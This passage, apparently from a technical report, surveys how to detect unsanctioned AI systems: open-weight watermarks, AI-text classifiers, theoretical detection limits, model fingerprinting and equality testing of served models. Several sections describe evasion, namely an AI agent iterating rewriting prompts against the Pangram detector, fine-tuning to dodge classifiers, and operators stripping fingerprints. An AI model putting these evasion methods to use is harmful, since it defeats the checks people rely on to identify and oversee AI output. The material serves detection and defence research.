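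WoE's 60% and OpenMark's 17% come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank WoE above OpenMark. KGW-D alone ranges from 8% to 95% at the same false positive rate, depending on the experiment. The experiments differ in their models, training data, test texts and watermark strength. Te Lintelo and colleagues also had to adapt KGW-D and GaussMark, which were designed for models without experts. The amount of training per step varies too. In another test by Bakshi and colleagues, 2,500 steps covered about 60 million tokens, or 24,000 per step, whereas te Lintelo and colleagues used at most 4,096 tokens per step when training their watermark into the model.

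The experiments do support comparisons within each row, where the newer method always did better than KGW-D. But its inventors ran the comparison each time, so some of the advantage may come from careful tuning of their own scheme.

The last two rows come from the same trained models. Their watermarks held up on news, which the extra training did not cover, but faded on the kind of text it did cover. This makes unsanctioned systems harder to detect, because an operator who trains a model for a particular job will mostly use it for that job.

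*Quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, damages the watermark much less. At a 1% false positive rate, WoE still detected 91% to 93% of texts with 8-bit weights and 86% to 90% with 4-bit weights. OpenStamp detected all of them in both cases. OpenMark's detection rate fell from 92% to between 77% and 91%, depending on the quantisation method.

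WoE's mark also passed to other models. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama-3-8B model on text from each of two marked models, the detector flagged 79% and 81% of its output, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% for similar models trained on unmarked text. A developer could therefore recognise some models trained on a marked model's output, but a positive result would not show whether the text came from the marked model or from one of these.

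Paraphrasing makes these watermarks harder to detect, as it does ordinary ones. After another model paraphrased the texts, WoE detected 35% of those from OLMoE and 57% of those from DeepSeek. In its own paraphrasing test, OpenStamp detected 91% of texts from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B.

Xue and colleagues also marked an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. Their detector caught 82% of its final answers at a 1% false positive rate, but the mark cut the agent's task accuracy by 8.4%, a much larger loss than for plain text. They did not test the agent's intermediate actions, which are often all that an outsider can see.

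### What a provable mark guarantees

The results above cover only the changes someone thought to test. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee against changes nobody had thought of. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on strong watermarks rules out such a guarantee against a sufficiently capable attacker, so the paper assumes a weaker attacker.

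The scheme uses the *biases* in the model's last layer, which are fixed amounts added to each token's score regardless of context. The developer adds a random number to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and keeps the list of numbers as the key. Tokens with large positive numbers turn up more often. The text detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text. The total should be about zero for unmarked text, but it grows with length for marked text.

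The proof treats the n biases as a point in n-dimensional space. Marking the model moves the point about ε√n in a secret direction. An attacker who knew the direction could move the point back, but otherwise has to guess, and in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random move makes almost no progress in any particular direction. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark takes a move of about εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is roughly 60 times the original distance, ignoring constant factors, and a model moved that far would write badly.

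So the guarantee is that an attacker can have an unmarked model or a good one, but not both. It depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker's uncertainty about the original biases follows a normal distribution centred on the published ones.
- The attacker changes only those biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that wider changes would not help, but leave the proof to later work.
- The text contains enough distinct tokens, and the model had real choices about many of them.
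- The attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch, since no mark could survive that.

The first assumption is the most doubtful in practice. Xue and colleagues point out that most open models, including the standard versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, have no biases in the last layer. A developer would have to add them, and an attacker who noticed them would know that the original values were all zero. The proof relies on the attacker being uncertain about those values, so it would no longer hold.

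The guarantee is also weak for texts of ordinary length. With ε at 0.3, the bound on missed detections is not very informative until a text has about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the roughly 300-token responses in the experiments had fewer than 100. Stronger marks did well against random changes to the biases. When Christ and colleagues added noise twice as large as the mark to OPT-6.7B at ε = 1, the quality score fell to zero out of 100, but the detector still caught at least half of the texts.

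The scheme also held up fairly well outside the theorem. When Bakshi and colleagues tested it after instruction training that was not limited to the biases, they still detected 70.7% of instruction answers, about the same as with OpenStamp.

### Marking is the developer's choice

No technical improvement can mark a model that its developer chose to publish unmarked. Releasing a marked version later does not fix this, because the old copies remain in use. The new mark is also easier to remove, since anyone with both versions can compare them and see what changed. For this reason, Bakshi and colleagues say that OpenStamp does not suit models whose original weights are already public, and te Lintelo and colleagues likewise rely on the unmarked weights staying private.

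A developer has some reason to mark a model, since the mark could reveal that a competitor had trained on the model's output. But the developer has to accept slightly worse writing, keep the original weights secret and run a detection service. A mark in open weights also identifies only the model and not the deployment, so a hospital's approved assistant and a fraudster's copy would carry the same mark.

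European rules do little to change these incentives. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, to help companies that build on them comply. The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), is softer. Its binding commitments apply to signatories that provide AI *systems*, such as chatbots. A company that only publishes a model may sign if it wishes. The Code says model providers are "encouraged" to make compliance easier for companies downstream, and its watermarking measure uses the same word for them. It defines "encouraged" as recommended but "purely voluntary".

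A business that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and offers it in Europe is therefore responsible for marking the output, though it may rely on a mark supplied by the model's developer or another company. The Code normally requires signatories to protect the keys they use to sign metadata, but it makes an exception where secure handling is impossible, as it may be when the system runs on a user's own machine.

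## Recognising AI output that carries no mark

Once a checker has set aside every text with a known watermark, the rest is a mixture of human writing and the output of unmarked models. A *classifier* is designed to separate the two by content alone, without a key or help from the model's developer. It can't identify whether a sanctioned model produced a text, so a checker has to use it alongside watermark detection. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, a perfect classifier would remove the 600 written by humans, which better watermark detection cannot do.

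### Scoring how predictable a text is

Language models tend to write text that other language models find predictable. The simplest detectors run a text through a model and average the log-probabilities it gives to the words. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that a high average suggests AI authorship. But contracts, recipes and famous speeches are also predictable, so they can score high even when a person wrote them.

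DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to many slightly reworded copies. Models tend to generate high-probability words, so almost any rewording of AI text lowers its probability, whereas rewording human text sometimes raises it. Scoring so many copies is slow, and a later version, Fast-DetectGPT, replaces them with a direct calculation.

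Binoculars (Hans and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for the subject of the text. It measures how surprising the text is to one model, then divides that by how surprising a second model's predictions for the same passage would be to the first, on average. If that average is 3.0, a text that scores 2.4 has a ratio of 0.8 and looks like AI output, while one that scores 3.3 has a ratio of 1.1 and looks human. An unusual subject, such as a beekeeping submarine captain, raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little.

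These methods need no examples of AI text, which ought to help with unknown models, but they have done badly in recent tests. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT existed. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Four public detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that Binoculars caught only 34% of texts that people and AI had written together, compared with 94% for a trained classifier.

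### How a trained classifier is built

The detectors that companies now sell learn from labelled examples. One of the best known is Pangram, made by Pangram Labs. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, describe how such detectors are made, and the process for Pangram is roughly as follows:

1. Collect millions of texts that people wrote before 2022, in dozens of subjects and genres.
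2. Have language models write a "mirror" of each one, with similar content and length.
3. Train a neural network to tell the originals from the mirrors.
4. Run the network on more human text, find the texts that it wrongly flags, add them and new mirrors to the training data, and train again.

Without the mirrors, the network might learn only that AI text is shorter or covers different subjects. Training the network on its own mistakes, known as *hard negative mining*, lowers the false positive rate. A network that wrongly flags one human text in 1,000 makes only about ten mistakes in a random sample of 10,000 human texts, too few to learn much from. A search through ten million would find about 10,000 mistakes.

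Trained classifiers have improved considerably since OpenAI released one in January 2023. In the company's own tests, that classifier caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Accounts differ on how GPTZero, another leading product, works. *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes it as a neural network trained on large collections of human and AI text. Epoch AI says it measures how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies through the text.

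GPTZero and Pangram can also return a "mixed" verdict. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both products very rarely gave the plain "AI" label to essays written before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's mixed and low-confidence verdicts as positives, its false positive rate rose about tenfold.

### How accurate detectors are on familiar models

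In 2024, the RAID benchmark, a collection of more than six million texts, showed that detectors failed easily on text that came from unfamiliar models or had been altered. Ren and colleagues write that modern trained detectors have largely saturated such benchmarks. This slightly overstates their performance, since figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that the commercial detector Pangram 4 missed about 13% of RAID's AI text.

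Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open detector on text from newer models. They gathered 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and had each of four commercial models write a counterpart to every passage. The table gives the results when a score of at least 0.5 counts as AI.

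| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| Open RoBERTa detector | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The open detector, trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, classified almost every passage as AI-written. OriginalityAI's high miss rate was mostly due to the threshold used. It very reliably scored AI passages above human ones, and with a separate threshold for each genre it missed less than 5% of them. Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds using the same passages they tested on, so a user could expect somewhat worse results. Pangram also handled most passages of under 50 words, while GPTZero missed many more of them and OriginalityAI returned no score for some.

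Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of AI detectors on a harder task, in which models imitated particular writers. The test used 495 human passages by 99 authors and two sets of 297 AI passages. In the first set, the AI wrote from a simple prompt, and no detector missed more than two passages. In the second, the AI read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, and Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre, with Pangram missing 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

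These samples are too small to measure very low false positive rates. Finding no errors in 1,992 human passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. The best evidence comes from Visokay and colleagues, who ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare online, and found that it flagged two. An open version of Pangram did much worse on pages from the same period. Its threshold should have given a 1% false positive rate, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Anyone who relies on a free detector should therefore test it on the kind of text it will examine.

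Pangram Labs' own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human-written text in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%. Independent evidence broadly supports the false positive rate, but the false negative rate holds only for text similar to what the company tested. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI text in languages other than English, and *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that it caught 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs extracted from PDF files.

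The imbalance is partly deliberate. Pangram says that several of its internal models detect disguised AI text almost perfectly, but that it is unwilling to accept the extra false alarms they raise. This suits a teacher or an editor, who could badly hurt an innocent writer by acting on a false alarm. Someone searching for a dangerous system might accept more false alarms to catch more disguised text, provided a flag only led to a closer look.

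Outside controlled tests, good detectors disagree more than their published accuracy would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. Nobody knows who really wrote those articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

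### General models as judges

A sanctioned system could also detect unmarked AI text itself. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text used to work poorly, but it now works about as well as a specialised detector. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models with a short prompt and one document at a time, without web access or examples. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%.

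On the full set of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human-written documents, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. The paper has an author at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, but the near tie favours neither company. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was also close to Pangram in accuracy and cheaper, at $27 per 1,000 documents compared with $376.

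The models may have seen the public test documents in training, which could explain some of this success. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested them on 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of these articles, which shows that they are not just remembering old benchmarks, though Pangram's classifications are an imperfect substitute for knowing who wrote the articles.

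Defenders with access to closed models have a clear advantage. The best open-weight judge, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was right about the prose 83% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly attributed 14% of the fully human documents to AI. The advantage may not last, since accuracy rose closely with general ability and open models are only months behind closed ones. People trying to avoid detection can also ask a commercial model to judge their text before they publish it.

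A general model can explain its verdict and quote the passages it relied on, whereas a trained classifier gives only a score. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a document must be human because it contained a date from before 2022. On documents with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy was 80% overall but 35% when it made this argument. Yet changing every year to 2026 in a set of 190 documents altered no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. The dates may therefore accompany mistakes without causing them, so an investigator cannot assume that the stated reason is the actual one.

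General models can sometimes recognise AI's contribution even when a person did all the writing. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly traced the ideas to AI in 98% of the stories. Other leading closed models did so in between 30% and 80%. Human text that a model has lightly edited remains hard to classify, partly because researchers disagree about what to call it. One benchmark counts human texts as AI prose after a model has changed a median of 2% of their words, while Pangram reports AI assistance only after more editing than that.

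### Models absent from the training data

The operator of an unsanctioned system may use a model that a detector's developers have never tested. To see how much this matters, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on rewritten abstracts and allowed each 1% false positives. A detector trained on the same version it had to recognise typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites.

Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions tested. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% (GPT-5) and 3.8% (Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta). Detection rates therefore fell because of a few abrupt changes, not steadily as detectors aged. A detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of text from the much later Qwen3.8, but one trained on GPT-4 caught less than 1% of text from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version.

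Commercial detectors have the same weakness. Pangram 3.3.2, released in May 2026, flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in the same study. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which came out in August. If an unsanctioned system used a model like Muse-Glimmer, a detector with excellent published accuracy might miss four in five of its texts.

A new model's vocabulary gives some indication of how well existing detectors will work on it. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of versions used each word and found that detectors transferred less well between versions whose vocabularies differed more (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. Anyone can generate a sample from an open-weight model on the day of its release and make this comparison, but they can't do so for a model that someone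 has altered privately.

Detectors can also miss text from older models. Those trained on OpenAI's latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that its detectors did worse on old, small models such as the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, probably because their training data contained little text from such models. Since copies of old open-weight models may stay in use, detectors have to cover a growing number of models.

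To cover the whole list, Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each version, and flagged any abstract that at least one detector flagged. This caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it was trained on some of them.

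A detector's accuracy can fall more when the subject changes than when the model does. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from five open-weight models that were not in the training data. It measured *AUROC*, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the collection of questions used in training, one detector scored at least 0.976 for all five models. On a different collection, another detector fell to between 0.50 and 0.61. The five models were fairly small and old, so this is weaker evidence about new models than the Muse-Glimmer result is.

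### Losing detection and getting it back

When a new model appears, detection can fall until the detector's developers collect samples of its output and retrain. Ren and colleagues observed this soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026. They had the model rewrite 100 abstracts, and Pangram classified 34% of the results as AI or AI-assisted. At the time, Pangram Labs was reporting 99.5% detection of the same model. Ren and colleagues suggest that their prompt, subject matter or text length may explain the difference.

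On May 13, Pangram released version 3.3 and acknowledged that the previous version had misclassified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human writing. Pangram measured a threefold improvement in detection for GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement for Claude Opus 4.7. Ren and colleagues also found a large improvement on GPT-5.4 with version 3.3.2, released on May 18. Detection had been weaker for about ten weeks. Training is not the bottleneck, at least for small detectors, since Ren and colleagues trained theirs in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. A company also has to notice the problem, gather new text and make sure that the fix does not flag more human writing.

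Tools that rewrite AI text to make it look human start the same cycle. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one of these tools, StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of long passages and up to 21% of shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones. Pangram Labs says version 3.3 of its detector caught twice as much commercially rewritten text as version 3.2. According to The Decoder, the company reports a 98.83% detection rate for Pangram 4 across 13 common rewriting tools.

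Those figures are for tools that the developers could study in advance. Ren and colleagues instead had an AI agent develop a rewriting prompt specifically against Pangram, using only the detector's verdicts as feedback. Pangram's detection rate on scientific abstracts fell from 96% to 27%. The researchers then ran several rounds against a detector of their own, retraining it each time on all the rewritten text so far. The agent needed 10 attempts to get past Pangram in the first round, 15 to get past the retrained detector in the second and 35 in the last. Retraining made evasion harder, but the agent still succeeded every time because it could always respond to the latest version.

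Altering the model may evade detection even better than rewriting its output. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Chakrabarty and others in which models fine-tuned on a particular author's style produced text that Pangram detected only 3% of the time. Some commercial providers offer fine-tuning and can refuse a customer or inspect the training data, but nobody can do that when the customer fine-tunes an open-weight model independently.

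Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues simulated the effect with a detector trained on abstracts from 2010, which recognised 86% of human sentences from that year but only 73% of those from 2020. Retraining for this kind of change is harder because developers can generate as much new AI text as they like but can no longer assume that recent text from the web is human. Companies can pay people to write under supervision, though paid writing may differ from what people write for other reasons.

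Detectors for images, audio and video have also performed worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between benchmarks and real use than of current accuracy.

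### The theoretical limit

Retraining has mostly worked so far, but it could not work if AI text became statistically indistinguishable from human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) bounds detection using the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two kinds of text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and people produce every text equally often and 1 if their texts never overlap.

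Every detector defines a set, namely the texts that it flags. Its true positive rate therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV, and it obviously cannot exceed 1. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV were 0.1, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.595. Better training would not help, and neither would a more capable judge.

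Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it applies to one sample at a time. If human and AI text differ at all, a detector given enough independent samples from the same source can tell whether that source is human or AI.

Suppose a detector's scores for human and AI texts both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AI average is half a standard deviation higher. For single texts, AUROC is only 0.64. Averaging the scores of 20 independent texts leaves the gap unchanged but divides the spread by √20, or about 4.5, so the gap becomes 2.24 standard deviations.

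| Texts from the same source | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 89% |

Judging an account is therefore much easier than judging a single post, which helps against an automated system that publishes a lot. But the last column shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss more than half its targets when false alarms have to be rare.

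The bound seems to matter less at present than the dispute might suggest. On the scientific abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors typically caught 99.9% of AI text with 1% false positives when trained on the right model, which requires a TV of at least 0.989. Ren and colleagues also found that, given suitable training data, human and AI text in their experiments could be separated almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time. So detectors failed on new models and rewritten text mainly because they had not yet learned the difference, not because there was none. Future models might remove the difference, but nobody has shown that they will.

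Ren and colleagues also built a detector that compares a batch of unlabelled texts with known human writing. It finds a line that keeps the known human writing on one side while putting as much of the batch as possible on the other. Human texts in the batch stay with the known human writing because they resemble it, while texts from the same new model resemble one another and end up together on the other side. This method caught 93% of the text rewritten to evade Pangram. It is less suitable for accusing anyone, because the figures for the last round of the contest imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences.

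The calculation for accounts also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue. If one person writes all 20 posts in a style that a detector mistakes for AI, every score will be too high, and averaging them will only make the mistake look more certain. Visokay and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the web, where the open detector's false positives clustered on particular sites, apparently because of the page templates. An account or website that mixes human and AI writing is also a problem because its average score will fall somewhere between those expected for each.

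## Identifying which model is behind a service

A classifier may show that an account writes like an AI, but not which AI. An investigator who can send the system questions may learn more from its answers. A *fingerprint* is a trait that lets an outsider recognise a model or its descendants. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic fingerprints, which come from ordinary training, from invasive ones, which a developer plants before release. Most of this research aims to help developers prove that someone has copied their model.

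Fingerprinting can address three different questions:

| Question | What the investigator needs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a known model? | Text answers | Ask chosen questions and compare the answers with a library |
| Does it derive from a particular model? | Both sets of weights | Compare the weights |
| | Text answers, if the developer prepared for this | Ask secret planted questions |
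| Is it the model the seller advertises? | Text answers and a trusted copy of that model | Compare the two sets of answers |

Some methods also use the probabilities that the suspect model gives to each possible next word, but services usually return only text.

### Recognising a known model

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models could name themselves correctly. SOLAR-10.7B and OpenChat 3.5 responded that they were OpenAI models, probably because their training data included OpenAI output. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

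LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight questions:

1. The investigator sends the questions. The types that work well include questions about the model itself, harmful requests, ethical questions and prompts that mix languages. A false answer is as useful as a true one if the model gives it consistently.
2. A separate language model converts each question and answer into lists of numbers.
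3. A small neural network combines these into a signature of 384 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar signatures to answers from the same model, even under different instructions and settings.
4. The software finds the closest signature in its library.

This version was right 91% of the time on 42 models, and 81% of the time on models added to the library after training. A version that only had to choose among the 42 was right 95% of the time. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with a model fine-tuned from it. If the model isn't in the library, the closest match is always wrong. An extra check for unfamiliar models was about 82% accurate.

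Operators can also make identification harder by altering the service's answers. When a simulated service did this for two types of question, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, though switching to other questions restored it. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a newer method that writes its questions based on the service's earlier answers, and reports that it outperforms existing methods.

LLMmap is much weaker at tracing a modified model to its source. When another team re-tested it in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the correct source first for only 5 of 22 suspect models, and among the top three for 11.

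### Comparing weights

Weights give much stronger evidence of descent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start from the fact that each layer of a network contains thousands of small units, and that the random numbers at the start of training determine which unit ends up doing which job. Two models with separate starts will have similar units in unrelated positions, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order. The test has five steps:

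1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how well the paired units' positions agree.
5. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well, and combine the p-values from all layers.

The measure in step 4 is the rank correlation

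r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. Suppose a layer has five units. If each one pairs with the unit in the same position, r is 1, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. If two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. With thousands of units, even a much weaker correlation is very unlikely to be chance.

Zhu and colleagues ran their test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor Llama 2. The test also did not flag as related two models trained on the same data from different random starts.

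This test has a provable false positive rate, but someone can defeat it by disguising a copy. A second test still worked against the disguises that Zhu and colleagues tried, including retraining individual layers from scratch. Its false positive rate isn't proven, but its results behaved like valid p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It can also trace parts of a model, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build Llama 3.2-3B.

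The operator of a hidden service is unlikely to hand over its model's weights, so tests that need them are mainly useful for models that someone has published or investigators have seized. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test for whether one model is derived from another, which can work from text alone. It requires a lot of text from the suspect model and the order of the original model's training data, which the developer may not want to disclose.

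### Planting secret questions

A developer can prepare for a text-only check before releasing a model. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the developer writes ten secret prompts made of random-looking characters and trains the model to answer all of them with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Ordinary examples in the training data help the model behave normally on other prompts. To check a suspect service later, the developer sends it the secret prompts and counts how many it answers with that word.

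After fine-tuning, models fingerprinted with the best text-only version still gave every planted answer in 11 of 12 tests, and 75% of them in the other. *KinGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing scheme, later re-tested instructional fingerprints and found that they did not reliably survive fine-tuning, and that a similar scheme, Chain&Hash, lost its fingerprints entirely. Merging the model with another quickly erased both kinds.

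The developer also has to decide how many matches are enough. Suppose that an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each of ten planted answers, independently of the others, and that three matches count as an identification. The chance of a false identification is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 3 to 10

or about 1.1 in 10,000. That may be good enough for testing one suspect, but a scan of a million unrelated services would produce about 114 false matches. If another 50 services really did run the model and all of them passed, only 50 of the 164 matches would be correct, a precision of 30%.

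A stricter rule reduces false matches but misses more altered copies. In the last column below, each planted answer is assumed to have a 40% chance of surviving fine-tuning.

| Matches required | False matches per million unrelated services | Altered copies found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,266 | 95% |
| 3 | 114 | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 62% |

The 1% figure and the assumption of independence may both be wrong. A model with no connection to the developer will hardly ever answer "hedgehog" in Japanese, so 1% is probably too high for this scheme. But because all ten prompts have the same answer, a model that gives it once for some unforeseen reason may well give it again. If the ten matches always occurred together, the false positive rate would be 1%, or 10,000 services in a million, whichever rule the developer chose.

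### When the operator fights back

When fine-tuning damages a fingerprint, the damage is usually accidental. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten recent schemes against an operator who wants to keep the model from being recognized. The operator has the fingerprinted weights, sells access to the model, and has no other model of equal quality. The operator also knows how the scheme works but not its secrets. The developer can only send the model questions and read its answers.

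The developer's check failed on every question for eight of the ten schemes, including instructional fingerprinting, and on 94% and 65% of questions for the other two. The model usually kept more than 90% of its accuracy on standard benchmarks, so customers would have had little reason to leave. The paper's abstract says the attacks can bypass all ten schemes "completely", which overstates the last two results.

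The 65% result is less damaging than it sounds. That scheme puts a statistical pattern in the model's answers on one topic, such as health, instead of relying on a memorised reply, much like the watermarks in open weights. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a fingerprint of this kind and reports that it survives instruction training. In the test by Nasery and colleagues, a question counted as a match only if an unmarked model had less than a 1% chance of producing the pattern. If 35% of questions still match and the results are independent, the three-in-ten rule would catch the operator about 74% of the time. Nasery and colleagues say that asking more questions would help the developer, but warn that it could also reveal the secret topic.

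They make four recommendations:

- The developer's questions should look like those of ordinary users.
- The planted answers should not stand out in the model's output probabilities.
- The check should not depend on the model repeating a memorised answer exactly.
- Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and an operator should not be able to discover them by questioning the model.

Some newer schemes follow the third recommendation. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the operator controls the whole service, and it accepts answers close to the expected one. KinGuard checks whether the model has learned a body of planted knowledge. Its robustness tests covered fine-tuning, merging and damaged prompts, which are much easier to withstand than an operator who knows the scheme.

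*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested its method against an attacker who knew every step of the method but not the developer's 200 private test texts. The attack only slightly reduced the similarity between the copy and the original, and strengthening the attack mainly made the model worse. But the method compares the models' internal computations, so it cannot check a service that returns only text.

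In each case the inventors tested their own scheme. LLMmap and instructional fingerprinting both did worse when other teams tried them, so it seems wise to discount these newer results until another team repeats them.

### Checking what a seller delivers

A customer who pays for a particular model wants to know whether the seller is supplying it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison between two sets of answers:

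1. Choose about 25 prompts.
2. Collect around ten answers to each prompt from the service, and as many from a trusted copy of the advertised model.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate how much more alike the answers are within each set than across the two sets.
5. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference this large.

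The quantity in step 4 is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the two. Suppose answers from the trusted copy agree with one another at 30% of positions, answers from the service agree with one another at 34%, and answers from different sets agree at 26%. The quantity is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.12. If only one shuffle in 1,000 gives a value that high, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

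At a 5% false positive rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models. It nearly always detected a switch to an entirely different model, but detected switches between closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 versions of Meta's Llama models that nine companies were selling, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of the flagged services differed from Meta's published weights as much as a different model would. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies and passed every test.

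The test shows that two sets of answers differ, but not why. The seller may have substituted another model, compressed the right one to save money, added a watermark or made a software error. An honest service can also fail the test because of the seller's hidden instructions to the model, according to *AgentProv* (2026). For agents, the paper instead compares which tools they choose in set situations, and this method told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

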